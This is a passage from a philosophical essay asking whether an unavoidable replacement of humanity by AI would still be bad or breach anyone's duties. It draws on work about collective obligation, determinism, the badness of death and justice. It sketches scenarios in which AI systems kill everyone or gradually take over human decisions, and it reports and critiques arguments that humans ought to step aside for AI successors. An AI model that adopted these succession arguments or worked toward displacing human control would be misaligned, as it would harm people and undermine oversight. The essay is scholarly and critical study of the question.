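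Wringe replies to arguments of this kind that a demand can have many addressees. Someone who shouts "Swimmers, jump!" tells everyone on the boat what to do without addressing any organisation. He also thinks collective duties make sense of emotions we might expect people to have, such as the shame of soldiers who did nothing to stop Hitler. Later, in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (2025), he argues that a kind of collective regret can be appropriate even if no existing agent could have prevented a harm, provided that people could have formed such an agent.

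Wringe is convincing about the boat, where each swimmer knows what to do. "Humanity, prevent your replacement!" is much more like the order from the loudspeaker, because a nurse in Lima couldn't work out from it what she should do. Collins leaves open whether small groups can have joint duties, and ten companies that each know how to stop are far more plausible candidates for such duties than humanity is.

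If humanity isn't an agent, the argument from inevitability is easier to make, because its premise that no agent can prevent replacement no longer requires showing that humanity as a whole can't. But an agent that can prevent replacement might not exist yet. Lawford-Smith thinks individuals have duties to help form such agents by signalling that they will cooperate if others do, persuading people, and starting joint action once enough people are willing. This can take as little effort as adding a name to an online forum. The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did something similar.

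She accepts an awkward consequence of her view. If people fail to form a group that could have prevented some suffering, we can lament the suffering but can't call it "avoidable", because no agent had control over it. Replacement by AI might therefore not count as avoidable even if a treaty that nobody negotiated would have prevented it. It seems more natural to say, with Collins, that people were able to prevent it together.

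Wringe also argues against Felix Pinkert's proposal that a group can do something only if its members have suitable beliefs about what each needs to do. If having a duty depended on such beliefs, people could reduce a group's duties by spreading pessimism. Someone who persuaded everyone that replacement couldn't be prevented would then release them from any duty to prevent it, even if it had been preventable all along. On Brennan and Southwood's definition, by contrast, discouragement that only makes people less likely to try doesn't make success infeasible.

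### If the builders could not have done otherwise

Someone might say that the people who build the replacements also had no choice. If the reason is only that others would have built them anyway, it is a bad one, since each builder could still have resigned. A more radical reason is determinism, since earlier causes would then fix everything the builders do. Nadine Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, discusses an argument by Ishtiyaque Haji that determinism would abolish moral duties. A simplified version of its first half runs:

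1. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to act otherwise than they do.
2. If nobody is able to act otherwise, nobody has an obligation to act otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever has an obligation to act otherwise than they do.

If this is right, the builders broke no duty, because they had no duty to do anything other than build. But people could still have duties that they fulfil. To rule those out as well, Haji adds the principle that a person ought to do something only if they are able *not* to do it.

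Elzein rejects that addition. She couldn't bring herself to maim a healthy child, even for money, but she thinks she surely still has a duty not to. She argues that it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but that a demand someone can't help meeting is an easy one. Vranas, by contrast, holds that nobody can have an obligation that is impossible to violate. Elzein agrees that nobody has a duty to make the sun rise, but because, in her view, our duties cover only what depends on our intentions. So she too can deny that anyone has a duty to bring about a replacement that will happen whatever they intend.

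That leaves the odd result that nobody ever breaks a duty. Elzein argues that this would make little difference to someone deciding what to do. For example, Ada will inherit a fortune if her uncle dies today, before he changes his will in favour of his two small children. He collapses while she is alone with him. If she walks away, it will turn out that she couldn't have called an ambulance and so had no duty to. But she doesn't know beforehand which choice is impossible, and her reasons for calling are her uncle's life and his children's future, which matter whether or not she has a duty. An engineer wondering whether to build a dangerous system is in the same position, so determinism gives her no reason to go ahead.

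Determinism also doesn't imply that replacement will happen whatever people decide. Elzein calls this inference the "fatalist's fallacy". If earlier causes guarantee replacement, they may do so through the builders' decisions, in which case different decisions would have led to a different outcome.

Afterwards, though, the builders could still say that they had broken no duty. Elzein admits that this seems paradoxical, and suggests that determinism may not threaten the kind of "can" that "ought implies can" requires. This is probably the best answer. If the builders would have succeeded in stopping had they tried, stopping was feasible for them, even if earlier causes guaranteed that they wouldn't try. Haji accepts that determinism may not threaten this "if they chose to" kind of ability, but thinks a person also needs the opportunity to use it. If he is right about that, every murderer has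 the same excuse, so it isn't specific to AI.

### Duties that remain

Suppose no person, company or government could prevent replacement, even by acting together. At least four kinds of duty could remain, each for whoever can carry it out.

- People could have a duty to make replacement peaceful rather than violent.
- They could have a duty to delay it. If AI systems were going to kill everyone, a ten-year delay would give most of the people alive at least some extra years, and many of them all ten.
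- They could have a duty to protect the people who are alive. In a peaceful replacement, the last generation would still need food, medicine and someone to look after them when they were old.
- They could have a duty not to take part, like the engineer whose colleagues would finish the work without her.

These duties can conflict. An engineer who resigns may lose her only chance to make the system safer, and someone less careful may take her job. Whether she should stay depends on how much influence she has, and people in her position may be tempted to exaggerate it.

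Some of these duties may exist only because other people are failing in theirs. Estlund calls such requirements "concessive". In his example, a professor ought to accept an invitation to write a book review and then write it. But if he won't write it, he arguably ought to decline, though he is still required to accept and write. In the same way, if replacement is coming only because governments refuse to cooperate, a city council might have to prepare for it, but the governments still ought to cooperate. Likewise, it might be right for countries to adopt and obey a ban on dangerous AI, but wrong to adopt one that only the most careful developers would obey.

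### When nobody is sure

The argument so far is based on the assumption that replacement is unavoidable, but people deciding what to do now can't be certain of that. Elzein gives an example that shows why this uncertainty matters. The power fails in a hospital, and only Sofia can reach the button that starts the back-up generator. It would be absurd for her to refuse to press it on the grounds that she has no guarantee it works and so doesn't know she can save the patients.

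Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but preventing replacement could be very expensive. Suppose a government is 90% sure that replacement is unavoidable, and thinks a serious attempt to prevent it would have a 50% chance of success if it is avoidable. The attempt's overall chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. That is probably too low for prevention to count as feasible in Brennan and Southwood's sense, so on their principle the government has no duty to succeed. But it can try, and it may have a duty to.

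In the three-futures example, humans continuing was worth 100, peaceful replacement 60 and violent replacement 10. If peaceful replacement would otherwise happen, an attempt with a 5% chance of securing the better future is worth 0.05 × (100 − 60) = 2 units. If we judge the attempt by its average result, it is worth making as long as the effort and resources it takes are worth less than 2 units and it does no harm. But a 4% chance that the attempt turns a peaceful replacement into a violent one would cancel the whole benefit, because 0.04 × (60 − 10) is also 2.

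## Whether an unavoidable outcome can be bad

The government's attempt was worth making because it had a 5% chance of closing the 40-point gap between peaceful replacement and humans continuing. If that chance falls to zero, nobody has a reason to pay for an attempt, but the gap remains. Anyone who says that an unavoidable replacement wouldn't be bad has to explain why those 40 points stop mattering. Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar question of whether death can be bad even though nobody can avoid it.

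### Six months of agony

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because of the goods they miss, not because being dead is unpleasant. Some people doubt that anything can be bad for someone who doesn't mind it. Nagel replies by describing an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. A custodian meets all his needs, but most people would think that something terrible had happened to him. To see why, we have to compare his life with the one he could have had.

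Nagel argues that death can be a misfortune even though nobody escapes it. He imagines that everyone was inevitably going to die in physical agony lasting six months, and asks whether inevitability would make that prospect any less unpleasant, and why a deprivation should be different.

It is hard to deny, as he implies, that agony is bad even when nobody can prevent it. The lack of anaesthetics in 1750 didn't make having a tooth pulled hurt any less. If AI systems were certain to torture everyone to death, the torture would be just as bad as if people could prevent it.

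His implication about deprivation is more controversial, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose again that a few governments make replacement unavoidable in 2060 by giving up control of AI. In 2059 peaceful replacement is 40 points worse than the best future available. In 2061 it is the best future available. If badness depended on what people could attain, the governments would have made peaceful replacement 40 points less bad, even though everyone who lives through it would have exactly the same life. By the same logic, destroying the only vaccine for a disease would make the disease less bad. It makes more sense to say that the governments changed what people should choose without changing the value of any future.

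Jeff McMahan discusses a similar puzzle in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). In his example, it becomes possible to raise everyone's quality of life shortly after a man dies. Raising it would make the life he missed a better one, so the puzzle is whether leaving it unchanged would spare him a greater loss. McMahan replies that this would change only the cause of the loss. The man would still have missed the better life, partly because he died and partly because other people did not make the improvement.

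### How possible a possibility has to be

Nagel didn't think the example of agony settled the matter. He wrote that we have to set some limit on how possible a good must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and he thought it wouldn't be one for us if humans were naturally blind. People think it tragic that Keats died in his twenties, but not that Tolstoy died at 82. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, gives the example of being unable to walk on walls. Flies can do it and he would be better off if he could, but he isn't unfortunate, because no other human can either. If enough people acquired the ability, he might start to feel unfortunate.

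Yet Nagel doubted that what is normal for a species settles whether death is bad. Moles have never known sight, but people know from living the goods that death takes away. Seen from outside, humans have a natural lifespan, but each person experiences their own future as open-ended. If people normally lived for a thousand years, dying at 80 would be a tragedy, and Nagel suggested that it may already be one that is simply more widespread.

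These comparisons are hard to extend to humanity as a whole. We judge that Tolstoy had a long life by looking at other people's lives, but we know of no other civilisations. If most civilisations lasted ten million years, ours would be dying young. If none had lasted more than a century after inventing AI, humanity's end would look more like Tolstoy's death.

Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, argues against counting unreachable goods. He starts with Fred Feldman's formula, which says that an event's value for someone is the value of their life if the event happens minus the value of their life if it doesn't. Feldman imagined dying in a plane crash on his way to Europe. If his life was worth 500 with the crash and 1,100 without it, the crash was worth −600 to him, and he called it a terrible misfortune. Draper accepts the formula but denies that a large negative result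 is enough to make an event a terrible misfortune. By the same formula, he loses something enormous every day that he fails to find Aladdin's lamp and get three wishes, yet it would be silly to be upset about that.

He therefore distinguishes what is "comparatively bad", or worse than the alternative, from a "genuine evil", which merits dread, sadness, disappointment or some other negative emotion. He thinks Nagel extended his point about agony to deprivation too quickly, because agony, unlike merely lacking a good, is distressing by its nature. He can't find a deprivation that is both humanly unavoidable and unquestionably a genuine evil, but he can easily list unavoidable ones that aren't, such as not being omnipotent or being unable to leap over tall buildings. He suggests that these may not matter precisely because they are unavoidable, since failing to find a magic lamp would be bad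 luck if the deserts were littered with them.

Draper also describes a kind of deprivation that clearly does matter. Suppose someone is highly likely to receive a large benefit, knows this, and hopes for it. An event that prevents them from receiving it and leaves them with a much worse life is normally a misfortune, and severe disappointment is fitting. This is why dropping a winning lottery ticket down a storm drain is a misfortune, but failing to win a million dollars for climbing Everest barefoot isn't, since the cold would stop anyone.

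He didn't claim that this was the only way for a deprivation to be a genuine evil, and he had doubts about dismissing every unreachable good. In one of his examples, all humans inevitably lose the ability to enjoy anything in the last six months of their lives. He was somewhat inclined to say that this would merit distress. One explanation is that a person needs some enjoyment, but not a genie, to do well. But someone in suspended animation for a million years would also enjoy nothing, and this would be no misfortune if their whole life still lay ahead of them. He thought that without a convincing explanation of why some unavoidable deprivations merit distress, any conclusion that they do had to be tentative.

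Draper's examples are of goods that no human could ever receive, which is a much stronger condition than being unable to prevent a loss. Nobody could have stopped the earthquake in the coastal town, but a healthy woman of 30 who died in it was, until that night, very likely to live for several more decades, and she hoped to. Her death meets Draper's condition for a misfortune. So his argument doesn't support the inference from "nobody could have prevented it" to "it wasn't bad". To use his argument, a defender of that inference would have to show that a long human future was never a real prospect.

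Whether a better future was ever within reach depends on why replacement is unavoidable. If AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, as Sutton has told audiences, then a long future with humans in charge may never have been possible. But if replacement becomes unavoidable only because a few governments give up control in 2060, humanity has a fair chance of something better until then, and losing that chance is more like dropping a lottery ticket. Sutton's four-step argument falls between these cases because it starts from the fact that no single organisation speaks for humanity, which is hard to change but doesn't seem as fixed as the laws of nature.

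### The choice of baseline

Anyone who calls a deprivation bad is comparing it with something, and the dispute is mainly about what to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the most widely accepted account of what is good or bad for people, which philosophers call comparativism. It is much like Feldman's formula:

V(S, E) = IV(S, W<sub>E</sub>) − IV(S, W<sub>~E</sub>)

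Here V(S, E) is the value of event E for a person S. W<sub>E</sub> is the actual world, in which E happens, and W<sub>~E</sub> is the most similar possible world in which it doesn't. IV(S, W) is how good S's life is in world W, counting both the good and the bad in it. If a man's life is worth 100 with a particular cup of coffee and 90 without it, the coffee is worth 10 to him.

The same subtraction works for whole futures, but the answer depends on how we describe the event. Suppose some kind of replacement was unavoidable, and the replacement that happens is peaceful. If E is "peaceful replacement", the most similar world without it is probably one where humans are replaced violently. Then the value of E is 60 − 10 = 50, and humanity has been lucky. If E is "replacement", the most similar world without it is one where humans continue. Then the value of E is 60 − 100 = −40, and humanity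 has suffered a loss.

In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) found the same problem in ordinary deaths. In his example, Mort, who is 30, dies today of a haemorrhage caused by his cancer. Without the haemorrhage he might have lived for a few more days in agony, so perhaps it was good for him to die today. Without the cancer he would have had a long life, so his death was a tragedy. Both judgements are correct because they rest on different comparisons.

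McMahan criticised Nagel for comparing death with any longer life that we can imagine. We can imagine miserable lives as easily as happy ones, and compared with those, anyone's death would be a mercy. McMahan instead compared death with the life the person would actually have had otherwise. To work out what that life would have been, he proposed imagining that the whole chain of causes leading to the death, not just the last one, had never occurred.

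He illustrated this with a young cavalry officer in the Crimean War. A soldier, Ivan, shoots the officer dead, but if Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. If we remove only Ivan's shot, the officer would have lived a few seconds longer. If we remove the whole chain of causes, including the war, he would have had a long life. By contrast, Joe is killed by a bus when he already has an unrelated disease that would have killed him within two months. Removing everything that led to the accident still leaves the disease, so he would have lived at most two months longer.

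Two companies racing to build AI are like Ivan and Boris. If one company's systems replace humanity a month before its rival's would have, removing only those systems suggests that humanity lost a month, but removing the whole race brings back the future worth 100. An asteroid already heading for Earth would be more like Joe's disease, because it has nothing to do with the race, and AI would then have deprived humanity only of the time left before the impact. The method gives the same answer whether or not anyone could have stopped the race, just as it doesn't matter whether anyone could have prevented the Crimean War.

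The method is less helpful if replacement results from something essential to humanity, such as curiosity. McMahan describes a woman, Genette, who dies young of an incurable genetic condition. She would never have existed without the condition, so removing the cause of her death removes her too. He thought we could accept that her death was no misfortune, compare her with a very similar woman who lacked the condition, or imagine the condition having no effects, even if that broke the laws of nature. He didn't choose between these options. If a species that lacked our curiosity wouldn't have been human, people who call replacement a loss for humanity face the same choice.

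The table compares the three futures against different baselines. It also includes an imaginary future worth 10,000, in which humans continue and nobody falls ill or grows old.

| Baseline | Humans continue | Peaceful replacement | Violent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best imaginable future (10,000) | −9,900 | −9,940 | −9,990 |
| What would have happened without the race to build AI (100) | 0 | −40 | −90 |
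| Best future people can still attain (60) | Out of reach | 0 | −50 |

Comparing everything with the best imaginable future makes even human survival look like a catastrophe, the problem Draper raised with Aladdin's lamp. If we instead compare everything with the best attainable future, choosing the best remaining option never counts as a loss, so even violent replacement would score zero if it were the only option left. The middle row avoids both problems, but it requires deciding what would have happened without the race.

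Peaceful replacement is 50 points better than violent replacement in every row, so the baseline doesn't affect which one people should choose. But people who accept all the same values can still disagree about whether peaceful replacement is a loss, because they use different baselines.

Their disagreement isn't merely verbal, though, because the comparisons have different uses. McMahan points out that Mort's doctors, deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage, should consider the life with cancer he would have afterwards. That comparison doesn't measure how much we should pity him. Similarly, a government choosing what to do in 2061 should use the best attainable future as its baseline, but we shouldn't use that baseline to judge how humanity has fared, since it leaves out whatever made the better future unattainable.

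In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan adds the Realism Condition, which holds that a person loses a good only if it was genuinely in prospect and something then prevented it. He compares a young man killed by a bus a week before he would have died of an undetected aneurysm with a very old and frail patient. The young man needed only to escape the bus and the aneurysm to live another 40 years, but doctors would have had to reverse ageing for the old patient to live that long.

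McMahan admits that the condition is vague, and describes a case it seems to get wrong. A boy of twelve dies of progeria, a rare disease that resembles very rapid ageing. Suppose anything that could have given him more time could also have rejuvenated the old patient. Then no further life was in prospect for him, and the condition implies that he lost nothing by dying, yet he still seems terribly unfortunate. McMahan answers that the boy's misfortune was to have run out of possibilities. Someone could say the same about humanity. Even if nothing better than replacement was in prospect by 2090, it might be a great misfortune that our possibilities ran out so soon.

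### When badness and lament come apart

Travis Timmerman rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that people should lament something if and only if it is bad for them. In *Why Lament a Bad Death?*, a short article for The Philosophers' Magazine, he imagines two assassins who independently shoot Trevor. The first bullet kills him one second before the other would have, so it deprives him of only that second of life. Yet it would be absurd to tell him he had nothing to lament.

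Timmerman argues that Trevor's death was not very bad for him by comparing it with a second case. A single assassin is about to shoot Amanda, and you can stop either her killer or the first of Trevor's. You should save Amanda, because she would gain many years and Trevor would gain a second. Since we should normally prevent the greater harm, her death must be the worse one. Trevor can therefore lament his death even though it is hardly bad for him.

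In *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you* (2016), Timmerman proposes that people should have two attitudes to their own death. One depends on when they could reasonably expect to die. The other depends on how much more good they reasonably believe was metaphysically possible for them, meaning possible in the widest sense, even if the laws of nature rule it out. A very bad death might therefore merit little concern. For example, a woman might die peacefully at 95, a week before a discovery nobody expected that would have given her another thousand happy years. Her death may be one of the worst in history compared with what would have happened if she had lived, but she did well by any reasonable expectation.

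Counting everything metaphysically possible seems to bring back the problem of Aladdin's lamp. Timmerman thinks that reasonable expectations limit this problem, but he hasn't worked out how to combine them with metaphysical possibility. There is also a simpler way to explain Trevor's case. McMahan distinguishes what a particular death takes from someone from their "overall loss", which can have several causes. Trevor's overall loss is the decades he would have lived if neither assassin had shot him. This explains why he has so much to lament, and it doesn't require separating lament from badness. It also explains why you should save Amanda, since stopping one of Trevor's killers would restore almost none of what he loses.

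In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman applies his view to a scenario from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in which everyone suddenly becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but there are no new generations. This is close to peaceful replacement, except that people don't choose it and no AI systems carry on afterwards. Scheffler expected widespread apathy and despair. Timmerman replies that the scenario needn't be bad overall for anyone alive, because people could turn to other worthwhile projects, such as fighting global poverty.

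Timmerman still thinks it would merit lament, because the world would turn out to contain much less good than people had reason to expect. He compares it to learning that a black hole will destroy a distant planet just before intelligent life appears there, when everyone had expected that life to thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody on Earth is worse off, but indifference would be the wrong response. He also notes that even the best outcome can be bad compared with other metaphysically possible ones. So on his view, peaceful replacement could merit lament even if it is the best future left. Whether it would leave the world with less good depends on what the successors are like.

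If only disappointed expectations merited lament, someone born in 2070 who has always known that AI will unavoidably replace humanity in 2090 would have less to lament than her grandparents. That would be odd, because the same thing is happening to all of them. Timmerman recognises this problem in the case of a teenager who knows that muscular dystrophy will kill him in his twenties. The boy expects nothing better, but he can fittingly lament his death because a much longer life was possible in the widest sense.

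### Bads that need no comparison

Some things are bad regardless of how they compare with the alternatives. Beglin reports in *Fearing Death as Fearing the Loss of One's Life* that Draper later distinguished what is absolutely bad, or bad in itself, from what is merely worse than an alternative. Pain is absolutely bad, while a wonderful massage from Bjorn is only comparatively bad if his partner Sven would have given an even better one.

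Draper also claimed that merely comparative bads never merit fear. Beglin objects that people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease often fear losing their abilities and their sense of who they are. If we set aside how unpleasant the process feels, he argues, the loss seems bad only in comparison with keeping those abilities, but it is surely reasonable to fear it. If he is right, a deprivation can be as serious as many things that are bad in themselves. But Draper's distinction still helps show which parts of replacement an argument from inevitability could affect.

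| Kind of replacement | Bad without any comparison | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | Pain, terror and the violence itself | The victims' remaining years and any further human future |
| AI systems gradually take over work and decisions, and people lose the means or the will to raise children | Poverty, humiliation and despair | Influence, the children people wanted and any further human future |
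| People freely choose to have no more children | Perhaps loneliness among the last generation | Any further human future |

Inevitability can't make anything in the middle column less bad, for the reason Nagel gave about agony. If violent replacement were the only future left, it would be the best attainable outcome, but it would still be full of suffering.

Killing is bad both in itself and by comparison with what else could have happened. Attacking someone who wants to live wrongs them, whatever the alternatives were. On Nagel's account, a painless death is also bad for its victim because of the years it takes away. This compares the death with the rest of the victim's own life, not with the best possible future for humanity. Those years were usually a realistic prospect until shortly before the attack, so even a strict limit on which possibilities count would normally include them.

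The argument from inevitability is most likely to succeed for peaceful replacement, which is almost entirely a deprivation. It is unclear who would be deprived. Nagel thought Beethoven's childlessness might be sad for Beethoven or for the world, but was not a misfortune for the children he never had. Similarly, humans who never exist aren't deprived of anything. If the last generation lives well and wants no descendants, it may not be deprived of anything either.

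The missing 40 points would then have to be a loss to the world and not to any person. McMahan, replying to people who doubt that death can be bad for the dead, suggested that an outcome can be bad because it excludes something that would have been good for someone, even if nobody is worse off. Many people accept this about a universe without life. Others think that nothing is bad unless it is bad for somebody, and they will say that peaceful replacement isn't bad. Their reason doesn't depend on inevitability, so they would have to say the same if humanity could easily prevent the replacement.

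### Unjust or only bad

Political philosophers have had a parallel dispute about justice. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust, and that we can call a state of affairs unjust only if someone is responsible for causing or allowing it. He thought it was meaningless to call the distribution of income in a free market unjust, because nobody decides how much each person gets. But he accepted that a situation nobody can change may be good or bad. Someone can therefore share Hayek's view of justice and still call an unavoidable replacement of humans by AI bad.

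In *The Feasibility Constraint on the Concept of Justice* (2013), Anca Gheaus argued against the common belief that justice can't require what we can't achieve. She thought we should call some situations unjust even when we can't fix them, partly because this gives us something to aspire to. Her view is compatible with "ought implies can", since a situation can be unjust even if nobody now has a duty to correct it.

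Draper has an example that seems to support Gheaus. A woman lives in a society whose deeply rooted sexist norms inevitably deny her the chance to develop her talents. He thinks she has suffered a misfortune and that resentment is fitting, because she ought to have had that chance. But Hayek could explain this case too, by saying that the people who exclude her act unjustly. A better test is a painful disease that strikes some children at random and that nobody knows how to treat. Hayek would call this bad but not unjust. Someone who follows Gheaus could also call it unjust, and take that as a reason to look for a treatment. Hayek's description seems more natural at first, but Gheaus's explains why people might think that society owes those children research as well as sympathy.

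If governments knowingly gave up control of AI in 2060, Gheaus and Hayek could both call the resulting replacement unjust, since particular people allowed it to happen. They would disagree about a replacement that was never anyone's fault. Gheaus could still call it unjust to the last humans, provided they had a claim to something better, while Hayek could say only that something terrible had happened to them.

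## What would be lost if the successors were as good as humans or better

In the running example so far, humans continuing is worth 100 and peaceful replacement is worth 60. Suppose instead that the successors are so much wiser and happier than we are that peaceful replacement is worth 130. The world then gains 30 points compared with humans continuing.

A net gain can still include a loss. Someone who drops £100 and then finds £130 has nothing left to be sorry about, but a widower who is even happier in his second marriage has still lost his first wife. People who agree that replacing humans with AI would be a net gain can disagree about which of these cases it would resemble.

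### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that we should replace ourselves if the successors would have much better lives. He assumed that people will be able to build artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, so they could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He also assumed that it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution gave us these because it favoured survival over wellbeing. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

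1. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.
2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are finite, so land, energy and materials that support humans could do more good by supporting artificial creatures.
4. So once people can design such creatures, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources.

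Shiller ruled out force and suicide. He thought humanity could end through each generation being smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He didn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he left open whether replacing ourselves would be an obligation or only the good and decent thing to do.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Shiller defended it by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. Both principles apply to choices that affect who will exist. In these choices we can't make a particular future person better or worse off, only choose between populations with better or worse lives. He concluded that if we shouldn't choose the worse population, we should choose the better one. He added that if future benefits counted for nothing,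 almost every policy with long-term effects would be wrong, since nearly all do some harm. This argument shows that benefits count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Many people would criticise a couple who deliberately conceived a child who would suffer, but not a couple who had an ordinary child when they could have had an exceptionally happy one.

Shiller thought our attachment to our own species was understandable but had no weighty justification. He answered the objection that imperfections give human lives depth by saying that designers could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be amazing luck if ours were already the best. He answered the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied. He also allowed that a few small human communities could remain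 for diversity's sake, which would be AI succession without replacement, since humanity wouldn't die out.

On Shiller's view, then, little would be lost, and most of the loss would fall on the people alive during the transition. His comparison between human and artificial lives doesn't depend on whether replacement is avoidable, but his advice to bring it about is pointless if it will happen whatever we do. The 130 is also less likely if replacement is unavoidable. Shiller's successors have good lives only because people chose their traits carefully, and people who had lost the power to prevent replacement might also have lost the power to design the successors.

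### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, where he asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it.

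If humanity is like a torch that has lit a better one, its end needn't be a loss to anyone. The article replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This doesn't refute Faggella, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too. But it does show a weakness in the metaphor, which assumes the disputed claim that people are only a means of carrying consciousness, as a torch is only a means of carrying a flame.

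An AI company researcher at the same event gave a different reason for accepting extinction. He said that because AIs learn from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. This reason gives humanity more importance than Faggella's metaphor does, because aliens who had never heard of us could carry the flame of consciousness but not the human spirit.

### Whether the date matters

Shiller supported his view by citing James Lenman, who argued that it isn't bad in itself for humanity to end sooner rather than later. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) accepted that humanity must end at some point. He thought the timing doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view, but does matter to people who are alive, because they want successors who will think about them and their work. He thought this wish could be a central part of an ethical life. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction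 and the Value of Our Efforts*, found the impersonal claim convincing.

If Lenman is right, an early extinction deprives living people of successors they care about, but the world as a whole loses nothing. AI successors who remembered us and valued our work might make up for some of the loss to the living.

The fact that humanity must end can't establish the impersonal claim by itself, since a person's death is just as certain and its timing still matters. Lenman can reply that the timing matters to the person, but that humanity isn't a person. He then also needs the premise that more generations don't make the world better. Someone who thinks every happy life adds value will want humanity to last longer, even though it must end eventually.

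Shiller would also find it hard to use Lenman's argument. Shiller thought the case for replacement was stronger because its benefits would continue through all later generations, perhaps in a perpetual utopia. If it doesn't matter impersonally how long humanity lasts, it is hard to see why it matters how long the utopia lasts. Shiller could answer that the quality of lives matters and the number of generations doesn't, but then a utopia that lasted a century would be no worse than a perpetual one.

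### Regret for the lesser good

A woman who turns down a good job in Lisbon for a better one in Oslo may regret giving up Lisbon without thinking she chose wrongly. Many philosophers have held that such regret is rational only if the two options offer different kinds of good. They reasoned that if pleasure were the only good, the better option would contain all the good in the worse one and more, so there would be nothing to miss. Thomas Hurka challenged this argument in an article that several philosophers discussed in 1996 on BEARS, an online review service at Brown University.

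Hurka (1996) held that you can reasonably regret losing a lesser good if it is a different instance of good that isn't part of the greater one. Someone who hears a whole symphony has no reason to regret missing a performance of only its first movement. But if you give one person a large pleasure instead of giving another person a small one, you can regret that the other person missed out, even if pleasure is all that matters. He thought the same about pleasures at different times and pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. Hooker (1996) thought Hurka had proved his point conclusively.

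Hurka based this on a general view that our attitudes to good things should be proportional to how good they are. If the better of two goods exists and the other doesn't, we should be glad about the better one but also wish, somewhat less strongly, that the other existed. If peaceful replacement is worth 130 and humans continuing is worth 100, we should feel 10 units of regret about the missing human future for every 13 units of gladness about the successors. The loss is the good in human lives that nobody gets to live, so it needn't fall on any particular person. Even if the successors kept all our music and jokes, human enjoyment of them would be lost.

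Stocker (1996) agreed that regret is rational when one person gains and another misses out, but thought this was because each person matters separately, so more than one value is involved. He couldn't see how to regret watching the film *Fargo* at one cinema instead of getting exactly the same pleasure from it at another. The dispute matters less for replacement, because humans and their successors would be different beings with different experiences, so both philosophers can allow regret. But Stocker thought a theory that counts only total pleasure, no matter whose it is, leaves nothing to regret once someone has chosen the larger total.

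These examples are about people who choose between two goods, but nobody chooses an unavoidable replacement. Hurka's general view still applies, because it covers any good that exists or fails to exist. But it seems to recommend some regret for every missing good, including the three wishes from Draper's magic lamp. Applying it to replacement therefore requires some limit on which missing goods call for regret.

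Stocker also mentioned regret at being unable to do better, which fits unavoidable replacement more closely and requires only one kind of value. Suppose a world where humans and successors both flourish would be worth 160. Someone who values only happiness can then regret both that the world will get 130 instead and that nobody can change this. But if Shiller is right that humans would use resources less efficiently, a world with both might be worth less than 130.

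### Keeping particular things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argued in *Rescuing conservatism* that we should have a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. (He isn't the Cohen who wrote about the surveys on "ought".) He thought people could value something as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to them, and not only for the amount of value it contains.

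Nebel (2015) explains in *Status Quo Bias* that if we would exchange a valuable thing for any equally good substitute, we care only about its value, not about the thing itself. We have a reason to preserve the *Mona Lisa* even if a slightly better painting would replace it, though other reasons could outweigh this one. Faggella's torch matters only for what it carries, so it is a good example of what Cohen opposed.

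Nebel also uses the story of Job, whose children die when God allows Satan to destroy his family and wealth. God later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret that new children replaced the old ones. Job couldn't have prevented the deaths, so the story also suggests that people can lose something irreplaceable even when they are powerless to stop it.

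Peaceful replacement differs from Job's case because nobody's children are killed. But humanity itself ends, along with its families, languages and institutions. If these are valuable as particular things, their end is a loss even if nobody is left to miss them, but if they are valuable because of their relation to us, the loss is ours, and the successors might not share it. Cohen's view doesn't settle whether the loss is greater than the 30 points the world gains.

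One objection is that all this is status quo bias, a preference for something because it already exists. In one experiment that Nebel cites, people choosing the colour of a new car tended to prefer whichever colour the researchers had arbitrarily made the status quo. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this bias. If someone objects both to raising human intelligence and to lowering it, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Similarly, someone who objects to successors worth 130 would also object to successors worth 70, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of value.

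A conservative in Cohen's sense can answer that humans needn't be the best possible beings. A change in either direction would destroy something valuable that already exists, which counts against it. Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's reversal test didn't apply to him, because they were discussing beliefs about the value of consequences. Nebel thinks that Cohen's view does favour the status quo, but that this can be rational. The view doesn't favour everything that exists. If a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right without expense or disruption, there would be no reason to refuse, because driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake.

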